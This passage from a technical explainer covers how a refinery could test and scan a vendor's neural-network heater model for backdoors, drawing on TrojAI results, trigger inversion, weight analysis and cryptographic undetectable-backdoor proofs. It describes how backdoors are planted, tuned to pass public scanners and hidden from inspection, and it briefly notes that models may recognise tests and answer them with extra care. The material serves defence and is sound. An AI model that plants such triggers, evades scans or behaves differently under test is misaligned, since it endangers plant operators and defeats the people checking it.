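A computer trying a million random readings a second would still need about three million years, on average, to hit the ten-sensor trigger.

Real sensor readings aren't independent or evenly spread. Fuel flow and flue-gas temperature rise together, and the heater mostly operates in a small part of the possible range. A trigger in that part would show up much sooner than the table suggests, while one outside it might never occur naturally. The attacker therefore has to choose between a trigger that occurs naturally, which a long test may also encounter, and one that the attacker must cause. An attacker who can falsify the sensor signals or switch the heater's fuel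 can cause the trigger on a chosen day, however unlikely it is to occur naturally.

Some triggers don't depend on the current readings. A network with ten inputs and no clock has no access to the date, but the program around it can, so a test in March won't reveal a condition that begins in December. The refinery can set a sealed device's clock forward, but not a hosted service's, and it may overlook a counter that runs from the day of installation. A trigger may also be a sequence, such as oil flow falling, recovering and falling again within a minute. If the program stores the last 60 readings from each input, each answer depends on 600 numbers instead of ten. Even if each number is sorted into only five ranges, there are about 10⁴¹⁹ possible histories.

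### Testing combinations instead of waiting for them

A tester can construct unusual readings instead of waiting for them to occur. Suppose an engineer divides each sensor's range into five bins, from very low to very high. Ten sensors then have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. Testing one combination per second would take 113 days, but if the refinery can run the small network on its own computer at a thousand per second, testing them all would take less than three hours.

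When each test is slow, as with hardware in the loop, testers usually settle for covering every combination of bins for each pair of sensors. Ten sensors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations, for a total of 1,125. Each test sets all ten sensors, so it covers 45 combinations at once. Covering all 1,125 takes at least 25 tests, and in practice a few dozen are enough. At least one of those tests would combine very low fuel pressure with very high flue-gas oxygen, so the set would catch a fault that appears throughout that pair of bins.

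A set of 40 tests may miss a fault that depends on three sensors, because any three sensors have 125 combinations of bins and the tests cover at most 40 of them. Covering every combination for every group of three takes at least 125 tests, and larger groups take more.

Even testing all 9,765,625 combinations leaves gaps, because each bin covers 20% of the range and the trigger's band may cover only 1%. A test at a random point in the right ten bins would hit all ten bands with a probability of (1/20)¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The method also doesn't test dates or sequences. It works best on inputs that can take only a few values. In the water-network experiment, the trigger was one of 4,096 combinations of pump and valve states, so a tester with one recorded attack could have replayed it under all of them and might well have seen the alarm disappear.

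Many constructed combinations of readings can't occur in a real heater, so nobody has a correct answer to compare with the model's estimate. An engineer can still check whether the estimate is plausible. For example, it should not drop below the oil temperature while the heater is firing, or jump by 40 degrees when one reading changes slightly. Later sections describe better ways to search for a trigger than trying individual inputs, and proofs that cover every input in a range.

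### The argument over very high reliability

Software engineers have long disputed how much testing can prove. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a program whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed one in a billion. That means about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take over a million years when testing one copy of the program, or 114 years when testing 10,000 copies.

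Butler and Finelli then examined the usual ways around the problem. Developers who fix each fault as it appears can extrapolate from the improvement in reliability. But in one experimental program, the trend implied that 23 faults had to be removed before the program was reliable enough, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed independently once in a million inputs, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can show such independence without testing for just as long. They cited an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would allow. A refinery that buys a second soft sensor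 as a cross-check faces the same problem, since models that two vendors train on the same records may well learn the same shortcut.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could show that it meets even their target. They thought this estimate optimistic, because someone must also decide whether each answer was right. The exception matters for a plant because a trip acts perhaps once in ten years, and its targets are thousands of times less strict than an aircraft's. Running enough tests to show a PFD below 0.01 or 0.001 is quite practical, but it is harder to tell whether the tests resemble real upsets.

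Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They asked what someone with no earlier knowledge should expect after watching a program run for a time t₀ without failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it survives a further time t is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one clean year, the heater's model has an even chance of another clean year and a 1 in 11 chance of ten more. They also doubted that a vendor's good record adds much. If a development method has succeeded all n times it was used, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). If a vendor's first nine models were sound, the chance that its tenth is sound would be 10 in 11.

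Their more basic argument is that software doesn't behave continuously. An engineer who has loaded a beam with ten tonnes needn't test it with nine, but software fails on particular combinations of events, so success at two points doesn't guarantee success between them. The heater's network is a partial exception because its units only multiply, add and cut off at zero, which means its estimate can't jump. The estimate can still change very steeply, however, and unless somebody proves a limit on the slope, it may drop sharply and recover between two inputs that tested well.

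Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied having set a fixed limit on what testing can support, which some readers had taken to be one failure in 10,000 demands. They wrote that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. With tests that long, doubts about the test equipment and the rule for deciding which answers are correct matter more than the number of tests. For example, a million more runs on the heater simulator won't resolve an engineer's suspicion that it models coked tubes incorrectly.

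According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the functional-safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software, most strongly at SIL 4, but another part states that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Can earlier evidence reduce the number of tests?

The main reply to the pessimists is that an assessor rarely starts from nothing. Zhao and colleagues turn earlier evidence into a number without asking the assessor to invent more knowledge than they have. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some ambitious target ε. The method then assumes the worst arrangement of everything else that is consistent with this statement. After n demands without failure, the confidence that the failure probability is no higher than the required limit p is at least

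θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the refinery needs 95% confidence in a limit of 0.001, and its target ε is 0.0001. The formula gives these numbers of clean demands:

| Confidence in the target before testing | Demands without failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

Good earlier evidence can save a lot of testing. An assessor who begins at 50% needs more tests than the 2,995 of the simple bound, although the two kinds of confidence mean different things. The danger is that earlier belief can replace testing entirely, as in the last row, where the assessor begins at 95% and the refinery tests nothing.

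Zhao and colleagues draw the earlier confidence from simulation, the record of similar systems, and checks on the simple safety subsystems around a learned component. Evidence from other sites also counts, but for less. In an example about self-driving cars, *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that 1,000 scenarios without failure in one setting replace about 120 in another. A vendor can therefore cite failure-free operation at other refineries, but those hours are weaker evidence than the same number of hours at the refinery where the model will run.

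This reply works much better for accidental faults than for a backdoor. A careful development process makes careless errors less likely but is no evidence against sabotage by the people who ran it. The vendor's earlier customers would also have seen nothing if the trigger never occurred at their plants. Because p is an average over natural demands, even a fully justified value doesn't describe what happens when somebody supplies the trigger on purpose.

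### Why the vendor must not see the test set

This arithmetic holds only if nobody fitted the model to the tests. A network with 4,929 weights can easily memorise 299 correct temperatures. If the vendor has the test cases, a perfect score may show only that the model was trained on them, and a dishonest vendor can check in advance that no test comes near the model's trigger.

Even an honest vendor can spoil the test by submitting repeatedly. A model that fails once in 100 demands has a 5% chance of passing a test of 299 demands. If the vendor submits twenty such versions, each trained from different random starting weights, and the refinery tests each on its own 299 demands, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. The refinery should use fresh cases for each new version, count the failed attempts as part of the evidence, and tell the vendor as little as possible about which cases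 went wrong.

The refinery has to set aside its secret test data before training, because the vendor usually trains the model on the refinery's own records. It should withhold whole months, including some unusual ones. Withholding random seconds would be useless, since the vendor would still have the seconds on either side. CISA and its partners advise owners to control who can view and change operational data, to specify in the contract how the vendor may use it, and to keep production data from leaking out of test systems. The refinery can still agree the pass mark with the vendor in advance, because that doesn't reveal the test cases.

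Tests of a hosted model cannot stay secret, because the vendor sees every one. The vendor can keep the inputs for its next round of training, or recognise a test and answer it with extra care. Some language models may recognise tests by themselves, which a later section discusses. Withholding data for tests also leaves less for training. If the heater burned natural gas in only one winter, the refinery must either give the vendor those records to train the model or keep them back to test it.

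## Can a scan of the model reveal a trigger?

A tester finds a backdoor only if a test input contains the trigger. An inspector who has the model's weights can search them for traces of a backdoor, a method called weight analysis. The inspector can also work backwards from a bad output to an input that causes it, which is called trigger inversion. Reese and colleagues describe how research teams tried both methods on thousands of models in the TrojAI programme. Other researchers have designed scans for buyers who can't see the weights.

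### Comparing the weights with those of reference models

The heater network's 4,929 weights look like random decimals, and an inspector has no standard for what normal ones look like. Weight analysis supplies a standard by comparison:

1. The inspector trains reference models with the same structure as the vendor's, say 50 clean heater networks and 50 with a planted trigger.
2. For each layer of each model, software computes summary numbers. They include the smallest and largest weight, the mean, the spread, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input in different directions.
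3. The inspector trains a classifier to tell clean models from backdoored ones by these numbers. A common choice is a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees.
4. Software computes the same numbers for the vendor's model, and the classifier returns a probability that it contains a backdoor.

The method can work because a trigger has to override everything else the network has learned. In a small network, that usually takes large changes to a few weights, which show up in the summary numbers. In a large network, many tiny changes can have the same effect. Reese and colleagues found that detection got worse as models grew, although they warn that other differences between the models may explain part of this. A network that is too big for its task also has many spare weights that an attacker can use. The heater's network is small, which helps the inspector, but it may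 still be bigger than it needs to be.

Swapping two of the 64 units in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the order of the weights in the file but not the network's estimates. A classifier that compares weight number 3,112 across several models may therefore be comparing unrelated weights. To address this, one TrojAI team sorted each layer's weights by size. For small digit-reading networks trained from random starting weights, sorting raised the detection score from 0.54 to 0.87, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. For some models that developers had adapted from existing ones, sorting lowered the score, in one case from 1.00 to 0.80, probably because the weights' positions already matched across models and sorting disrupted that match.

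An adapted model is generally easier to inspect, because the inspector can subtract the original weights and study only the changes. If the heater's vendor adapts one base model for all its customers, the refinery should ask for the base model too. But subtraction would not reveal a backdoor already in the base model.

Weight analysis is fast. One team's software scanned a whole round of malware detectors in about ten minutes. But it gives the inspector only the probability that a model has a backdoor, not a trigger to test. The reference models must also closely resemble the vendor's model. For example, rounding the weights to fit a field controller changes their statistics in ways that can imitate or hide a backdoor, so the inspector should round the reference models the same way.

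### Searching backwards for the trigger

Trigger inversion began with image classifiers, which are the easiest place to see how it works. Suppose a model reads traffic signs, and the inspector suspects that some small sticker makes it report a speed limit. Software then looks for the mask m and the pattern v that make this sum as small as possible:

(1/N) · Σ ℓ(f(x′ᵢ), t) + λ · Σ mⱼ

where x′ᵢ = (1 − m) · xᵢ + m · v

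The symbols have these meanings:

- xᵢ is one of N clean images of other signs.
- v is a set of replacement pixels, the same for all N images.
- m holds a number mⱼ between 0 and 1 for each pixel: 0 keeps the original pixel, and 1 replaces it with the one from v.
- f(x′ᵢ) is the model's answer to the altered image x′ᵢ.
- t is the suspected target answer, here "speed limit".
- ℓ is a penalty that grows as the model's answer moves away from t.
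- λ sets how heavily the sum penalises a large mask.

The software starts with a random mask and pattern, uses the model's weights to calculate which small adjustment would lower the sum, makes that adjustment and repeats. Training uses the same method, but the scan changes the input instead of the weights.

A picture of a speed-limit sign pasted over the whole image will make any good model report a speed limit, so finding a pattern that works doesn't by itself prove that the model has a backdoor. The inspector therefore repeats the search for every possible answer and compares the sizes of the masks. If most answers need a mask of several hundred pixels and one needs only twenty, that answer is probably the target of a backdoor. The inspector then puts its pattern on images that the search didn't use and counts how often the model gives that answer.

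All these searches take time. A team at Purdue University cut scanning time by 62% to 99% by concentrating on the answers for which the mask was shrinking fastest. Some older methods took an average of 50 hours to scan one object detector, a model that finds and labels several things in an image, but TrojAI allowed only ten minutes. The Purdue team wrote a specialised version of its method that finished in a few hundred seconds.

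The method assumes that the trigger is small and always looks much the same, so it can miss a trigger that tints the whole image. Accidental weak spots in clean models also cause false alarms.

### How well the scans did in TrojAI

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran TrojAI's tests. The test teams trained 19,264 models, about half of them with triggers, from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion weights. Each round covered one kind of task. The research teams received some labelled models to learn from, then submitted their detectors as sealed software packages. NIST ran these offline on hidden models, so nobody could study those models by hand. Because teams could submit roughly every twelve hours, they could gradually tune a detector to the hidden set. NIST kept a further set of models to check for this.

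At first, NIST scored the detectors by cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. If a detector gives a clean model a 90% chance of being backdoored, the penalty is 2.3, but at 99.9% it is 6.9. Teams learned to cap their probabilities, which improved their scores but did not help them find more backdoors. The programme later switched to the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one.

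The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list for each type of method in selected rounds.

| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Text models, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| PDF malware detectors, December 2022 | 0.99 | none listed |
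| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Grid-crossing agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grid-crossing agents with random layouts, August 2023 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detectors, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

These figures overstate how well a scanner is likely to work for a refinery, because each is the best of several attempts and a refinery has to choose its scanner before it knows which will do best. The two object-detector rounds show how much the choice matters. One method, which looks for a simple weighted sum of the weights that separates clean from backdoored models, scored 0.96 in August 2022. In February 2023, none of its seven variants scored above 0.56, barely better than guessing. The earlier round used two model structures and a single dataset, while the later one used several of each. A classifier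 trained on a narrow set of reference models can learn features peculiar to those models instead of the signs of a backdoor.

Moving scanning methods to another domain was harder still. Reese and colleagues write that a technique that works for images often fails for language, and that teams had to do significant work to adapt their methods each time. A good score on images is therefore weak evidence that a scanner will work on a model for a heater.

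False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI because detectors flagged ordinary model errors as signs of triggers. To limit this, the test teams set a minimum accuracy for the models they released. A vendor's soft sensor trained on limited records may well fall below such a minimum, and a scanner would then probably flag clean models more often than in TrojAI.

### Agents and malware detectors

Two groups of TrojAI models resemble those used in industrial plants. The reinforcement-learning agents choose actions, like the controller at Yokkaichi, and the cyber models classify files or network traffic, like an intrusion detector.

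The agents in the table cross a grid without stepping on lava, unless they see the trigger. A team led by SRI International, a US research institute, got the best results without searching for the trigger at all. It measured how sensitive each agent's choices were to what the agent saw:

J = ∂a/∂x

Here x is one number in the agent's view, a is the agent's score for an action, and J is how much a changes when x changes slightly. In a clean agent, lava ahead lowers the score for moving forward. Reese and colleagues show an example of a backdoored agent that lacks this effect, even with no trigger in view. They trained a classifier on J values from known agents. A detector developed on the fixed grid scored 0.98 on the random layouts without adjustment. That is unusually good transfer, although both rounds had the same hazard and bad behaviour.

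An engineer could try something similar on a firing controller by raising the tube-temperature input slightly and checking that the fuel valve closes a little. This would expose a controller whose response to overheating had weakened everywhere, but would miss one that responds wrongly only near its trigger.

The grid agents choose from a few separate moves, unlike a controller that can set a valve to any position. TrojAI's closest match to a plant was a simulated vehicle that read continuous distance measurements and drove two wheels. Its trigger was the position of other moving objects around it, such as when they flanked it. The test team trained 240 of these models, but the report gives no weight analysis or trigger inversion scores for them. The near-perfect scores for agents are therefore weak evidence about continuous control.

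Among the cyber models, the PDF malware detectors are the most like the heater model. Each detector takes as input a list of 135 numbers describing a file, such as its page count, rather than the file itself. The networks had two to seven layers, and the triggers set 3 to 30 of the most influential numbers to very common or very rare values. Weight statistics separated clean from backdoored models with an AUC of 0.99, which is encouraging for scanning a small network that reads ten sensors.

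The botnet round is closer to a plant's intrusion detector. Its models took the first 784 bytes of a network session as input, treated as a small greyscale image. The results were poor. At an AUC of 0.72, a backdoored model gets a lower suspicion score than a clean one in 28% of pairs. One reason may be the size of the models. The dataset sizes imply about 60 megabytes per traffic model and 170 kilobytes per PDF model, while the heater's network would take about 20 kilobytes. The teams also had only 48 labelled models to train on in the botnet round, compared with 120 in the PDF round.

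Detection also depends on how the attacker chooses the trigger. While preparing the Android round, the test team tried an existing detector, which scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one method of choosing trigger values.

### Scanning a model that the buyer can't open

A buyer with a sealed device can't analyse the model's weights or compute the gradients that guide trigger inversion. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) presents a scan designed for this situation. It assumes that a developer gets a model from an untrusted firm for use in a safety-critical system and must check it before deployment with only black-box access, a few clean samples and one copy of the model.

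The scan looks for a trigger with a high attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = triggered inputs that produce the attacker's chosen output / all triggered inputs

Most attackers need a trigger with a success rate above 95%, so a backdoored model should have one. The developer first chooses a template, such as a small patch somewhere in the image, and the software then searches for the trigger by simulated annealing. It starts with a random patch, changes one detail at a time, such as a pixel, the shape or the position, and measures the success rate after each change. It keeps every change that helps. Early on, it also keeps many changes that make things worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck on a mediocre patch, but it keeps fewer of these as the search continues.

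Popovic and colleagues use a smoothed success rate that also registers partial progress, because a slightly better patch may not yet change any of the model's answers and so may leave the plain rate unchanged. The two rates have a correlation of 0.9998. They report that the scan performed almost perfectly across a wide range of attacks, models and datasets. However, the scan can find only triggers that fit one of its templates, and all the templates are ways of altering images.

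For the heater, a template might be "two to five sensors held at fixed values", and the software could measure the average drop in the estimated temperature. Trying 10,000 candidates on 100 stored readings each would require a million estimates. That would take over 11 days on a device that produces one estimate a second, or about 17 minutes on a computer that produces a thousand a second.

The search works only if a near miss already lowers the estimate a little. If the estimate stays normal until all five sensors are inside narrow bands, every candidate scores zero until one happens to hit the trigger, and the search is no better than random testing. Full access to the model doesn't remove this difficulty, because trigger inversion also needs the output to change gradually as inputs approach the trigger.

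### Auditing the firm that trains the model

*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a consumer-protection authority order a model from a training service and check whether the service tampered with it. The authority supplies the data and knows the full training recipe, including the model's structure and settings. Training runs differ even without tampering, so the authority can't simply repeat the training and compare the files.

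The authority therefore trains its own pool of fewer than 30 models with the same recipe on computers it trusts. Half are clean and differ only in chance details, such as their random starting weights. The other half have a planted backdoor. The authority then computes a score for the model it ordered:

s = median of d(θ, θ₁), …, d(θ, θₘ)

Here θ is the ordered model, θ₁ to θₘ are the clean models in the pool, and d measures how differently two models behave. If s is above a threshold, the authority treats the model as backdoored. It chooses the threshold that gives the highest value of J = TPR + TNR − 1 on its own pool, where TPR is the share of backdoored models it catches and TNR is the share of clean models it passes. (This J, known as Youden's, has nothing to do with the sensitivity above.)

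The protocol targets semantic backdoors, whose triggers have no fixed pattern, such as any car with racing stripes. They respond to natural inputs that are unlike the ordinary training data. The models would agree on ordinary inputs, so the authority needs inputs on which they might disagree. The most reliable version of the protocol uses the models themselves to generate these inputs, avoiding anything that resembles clean data. The authority also asks the provider to train the model adversarially, on inputs altered slightly in the most damaging way. Berta and colleagues report that this version often separated clean and backdoored models completely and beat existing detectors. They tested only image classifiers.

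A refinery could use this method on the model it receives. It already has the operating records, and training 28 networks of 4,929 weights takes little compute. The comparison would suit a condition like the switch to natural gas, where every reading is plausible but the combination is missing from the records. However, the refinery would need to train its networks with the vendor's recipe, which the vendor may regard as a trade secret. If the refinery guesses the recipe wrongly, even a model without hidden behaviour will look different from the pool because it was trained differently.

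A pool this small also gives only an imprecise estimate of the false-alarm rate. Even if all 14 clean models pass, the rule for runs without failures puts the 95% upper limit at about 19%. A test order can also miss tampering, since a vendor that passes an authority's audit may still tamper with the refinery's model, especially if it can recognise the audit.

### Tracing each sensor's share of the answer

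A method from the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment and university partners needs no reference models. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, use the fact that in a network like the heater's, the units that output zero for a given reading drop out, and the rest of the network reduces to a simple weighted sum:

estimate = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₁₀x₁₀

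Each sensor j then contributes φⱼ = βⱼxⱼ to the estimate. The weights β change from reading to reading as different units switch on and off.

The inspector calculates these contributions for every record and uses software to group records with similar contributions. The largest group should represent normal behaviour, so the inspector looks for sensors whose average contribution in a smaller group is very different from their average in the largest. Suppose fuel pressure usually adds about 5 degrees to the model's estimate for the heater, but in one small group it subtracts 35. An engineer finds that in those records the pressure is always within the same narrow band. That band could be a trigger or a legitimate operating mode, and the engineer has to know the heater to tell which.

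Høyheim and colleagues tried this on a network intrusion detector with 121 inputs and about 10,500 weights, roughly twice as many as the heater model has. They built it from about 1.9 million traffic records and planted a trigger in a field that limits how far a data packet may travel. They call their evidence promising.

The method works only if the data contain the trigger. In the experiments, it was enough for 1% of the records to contain it. A refinery could meet this condition if it had the vendor's poisoned training data, but not if it had only its own clean records, which would lack the readings that switch on the backdoor. The method may be more useful for finding accidental shortcuts, which can show up in ordinary operating records.

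### What changes for sensors and temperatures

A scanner built for image classifiers would need several changes before it could check the heater model. The most basic problem is that it relies on the right answer usually staying the same when the input is changed, as when someone puts a sticker on a stop sign. In the heater, lowering the fuel flow should make the tubes cooler. A search for inputs that lower the model's estimate by 40 degrees would therefore quickly find a reduced fuel flow, for which the lower estimate is correct.

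The scan therefore needs an independent estimate g(x) of what the temperature should be, from a simulator or from clean reference models. One way to adapt the objective would be to minimise

(1/N) · Σ [max(0, 40 − (g(x′ᵢ) − f(x′ᵢ))) + μ · R(x′ᵢ)] + λ · Σ mⱼ

The first term falls to zero once the vendor's model f reads at least 40 degrees below the independent estimate. R measures how badly the altered readings violate the heater's physics, and μ sets its weight. The rest is as before, with sensors in place of pixels. This is a sketch, not an established method, and its results would be only as reliable as g. For example, if the reference models fail to account for coke in the same way as the vendor's model, f and g will give the same wrong temperature.

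The inspector also can't use the usual method of judging whether a trigger is abnormally small. A classifier with 40 possible answers gives 40 masks to compare, but the heater model has only one output. One TrojAI team's shortcut fails for the same reason. It adds up the weights that lead to each answer and looks for an unusually large total, but the heater model has only one total. The inspector could instead run the trigger search on both the vendor's model and clean reference models. If changing two sensors lowers the vendor model's output by 40 degrees, and the clean models' outputs never drop by more than 6, there is reason to suspect the vendor's model.

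If the program also uses past readings, the search grows, because the mask has to cover every stored reading from each sensor. The software should allow only changes the equipment could produce. Steel, for example, can't cool by 50 degrees in a second. On/off inputs, like the pump reports in the water-network experiment, have no slope to follow, so the software has to try combinations, as DeBackdoor does.

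None of these four works gives a detection rate for a model that estimates a quantity from a sensor time series. TrojAI came closest with object detectors in which a trigger could shift the position of a box, which is a numerical error, but its scores for those rounds combine such triggers with other kinds. The PDF result suggests that a scan can find triggers in small networks that read lists of numbers. To learn the detection rate for its own heater model, though, a refinery would have to plant triggers in copies of the model and count how many the scanner finds.

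### What an alarm is worth

Suppose one vendor model in 1,000 contains a backdoor, and the refinery's scanner flags 90% of the backdoored models and 5% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 clean models, so only 1.8% of the 5,085 flagged models have a backdoor. The scanner clears the other 94,915 models, but ten of them, or about 1 in 9,500, have a backdoor.

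The same scanner looks very different if backdoors are more common:

| Share of models that are bad | Alarms that are right | Chance that a cleared model is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 1 in 9,500 |
| 1 in 100 | 15% | 1 in 940 |
| 1 in 10 | 67% | 1 in 87 |
| 1 in 2 | 95% | 1 in 11 |

In TrojAI, about half the models were backdoored, so a scanner with these error rates would have been right in 95% of its alarms. Nobody knows what share of industrial models are backdoored, and one in 1,000 is only an assumption. If it is roughly right, the refinery would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 0.09% for half of the alarms to be right. Demonstrating that rate would require scanning about 3,300 clean models without a false alarm. TrojAI's largest hidden test set had 504 models, including both clean and backdoored ones.

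A second scan helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. If a second scanner has the same error rates, errs independently of the first and also flags the model, the chance that the model is bad rises from 1.8% to about 24%. If both scanners mistake the same harmless shortcut for a trigger, the second scan repeats the false alarm.

The 90% catch rate also applies only to backdoors like those used to measure it. A vendor that plants a backdoor can run a public scanner before delivery and adjust the model until it passes. The 1 in 9,500 chance would then no longer hold.

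An alarm from trigger inversion is more useful than one from weight analysis because it comes with a candidate trigger. The refinery can feed the trigger readings to the model on a simulator and check whether the controller opens the fuel valve while the tubes are hot. If the refinery has only a suspicious weight score, it can only ask the vendor for an explanation or refuse the model, and at these rates most of the models it refused would be clean.

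## Can a behaviour be hidden so well that no scan finds it?

TrojAI's test teams planted triggers that worked reliably, but they did not try to defeat every possible scanner. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that an attacker can hide a backdoor from all of them in some settings, as long as certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

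### What "undetectable" means

The definition compares an honest training procedure, which returns a model h, with a dishonest one, which returns a model h̃ and a secret key. Anyone with the key can work out a small change to any input that makes h̃ give a different answer. For the heater, they could lower the estimate by 40 degrees by making small changes to the ten readings.

An inspector's test A receives one of the two models and outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. Its advantage is

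|Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1]|

A scanner's advantage is the share of backdoored models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags. A scanner that flags 90% of backdoored models and 5% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.85, and a coin toss has an advantage of 0. A backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test has a negligible advantage, meaning one that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other power of 1/n as the problem size n grows. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n. An inspector with unlimited time might still detect the backdoor.

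A backdoor is black-box undetectable if tests that only query the model cannot detect it, and white-box undetectable if even an inspector who has the weights and the training data cannot detect it.

### What the theorems prove

The black-box theorem applies to every training procedure and assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that a computer can calculate quickly but can't feasibly reverse, and most of modern cryptography depends on them. If they exist, a dishonest trainer can give any model a backdoor that no efficient test can detect through queries.

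Goldwasser and colleagues prove the stronger result that, without the key to this backdoor, no efficient search can find even one input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, even if the searcher has the weights. Trigger inversion would therefore fail. An inspector who reads the weights might still notice something odd in the model, because the theorem doesn't guarantee that the mechanism itself is hidden. The backdoor is also non-replicable, which means that people who have seen triggered inputs can't use them to make new ones. A refinery, for example, couldn't work out the next trigger from its log of an earlier attack.

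The white-box theorem covers only particular kinds of model. The main one is a network with a single hidden layer, where the trainer draws the hidden layer's weights at random and adjusts only the output weights. Engineers call this method random Fourier features. The proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on the same assumption. If it holds, an efficient inspector with all the weights and data does essentially no better than guessing at detecting the backdoor. A similar result covers random one-layer networks built from the same kind of unit as the heater's, and assumes that a statistical problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard. These backdoors are replicable, meaning that anyone who sees one triggered input beside its original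 can trigger the model on any other input.

In the white-box case, the dishonest trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. A vendor could therefore prove that it had trained the model as specified and still deliver one with a backdoor. To prevent this, the buyer would have to supply the random numbers or get proof that they were truly random. Goldwasser and colleagues add that such proofs suit a vendor that only rents out computing power, and are much harder to arrange with one that sells its expertise.

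*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends white-box undetectability to models whose makers deliberately scramble the finished program, but the result requires stronger assumptions.

The original white-box theorem does not cover the heater's network, because the network has two hidden layers and the vendor trains both. Goldwasser and colleagues call their white-box result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive ordinary training. The theorems also describe what happens as n grows, so they give no figure for a network with ten inputs and 4,929 weights.

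The black-box theorem matters more to a refinery with a sealed device or a hosted service. However many inputs its engineers test, they can't rule out a backdoor from a vendor skilled enough to build the kind the theorem describes. A clean result is still evidence against cruder backdoors. The next section covers mathematical proofs that limit the model's output, which don't depend on finding a trigger.

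### Backdoors planted only through data

An attacker who only supplies training data is in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such an attacker can't plant a rule that is easy to install but too hard for a defender to reconstruct.

Suppose the attacker has a secret rule V, where V(x) = 1 if the readings x contain the trigger and 0 if they don't. The attacker gives the vendor m records. Those with V(x) = 1 have a tube temperature that is 40 degrees too low, and the rest are correct. Training turns this sample S into a model. Let B(M, x) be 1 if model M misbehaves on x, and 0 otherwise. Now consider the function

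h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

If the attack has worked, the model misbehaves on triggers and almost nowhere else, so h is nearly the same function as V. If the backdoor fails to act on a share ε₁ of triggers and acts wrongly on a share ε₀ of other inputs, h disagrees with V on at most max(ε₀, ε₁) of inputs. The attacker's training run is therefore a way of learning V from m labelled examples. A defender who has m examples marked "trigger" or "not trigger" can run the same procedure and get an equally good copy of the rule. Because installing a rule through labels amounts to learning it, nobody can install a rule this way if no efficient procedure can learn it.

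Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the software multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the products, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained a model to misbehave on triggers, and the defender trained another copy of the same model to recognise them, with equally large samples. These are the accuracies on new lists for one of the four, Qwen2.5-7B, where 0.5 is guesswork:

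| Triggers in the sample | Easy rule, attacker | Easy rule, defender | Hard rule, attacker | Hard rule, defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The other three models followed the same pattern. Under the hard rule, the attackers' models scored 0.82 to 0.87 on the lists they had trained on, so they had memorised many examples without finding the rule. Both rules were secret, but the defender failed only against the hard one, which the attacker couldn't install either. With only 16 numbers, the hard rule is too hard for ordinary training but not for every possible method, so the experiment doesn't test full cryptographic strength.

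In a second experiment, the trigger was a set of one to ten pieces of text that all had to appear in the input. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error, trying sample sizes from 30 to 10,000 in roughly threefold steps. Their typical figures were never more than one step apart. Three published attacks, which use grammar, writing style or word statistics as the trigger, gave similar results. The attackers scored 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defenders 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

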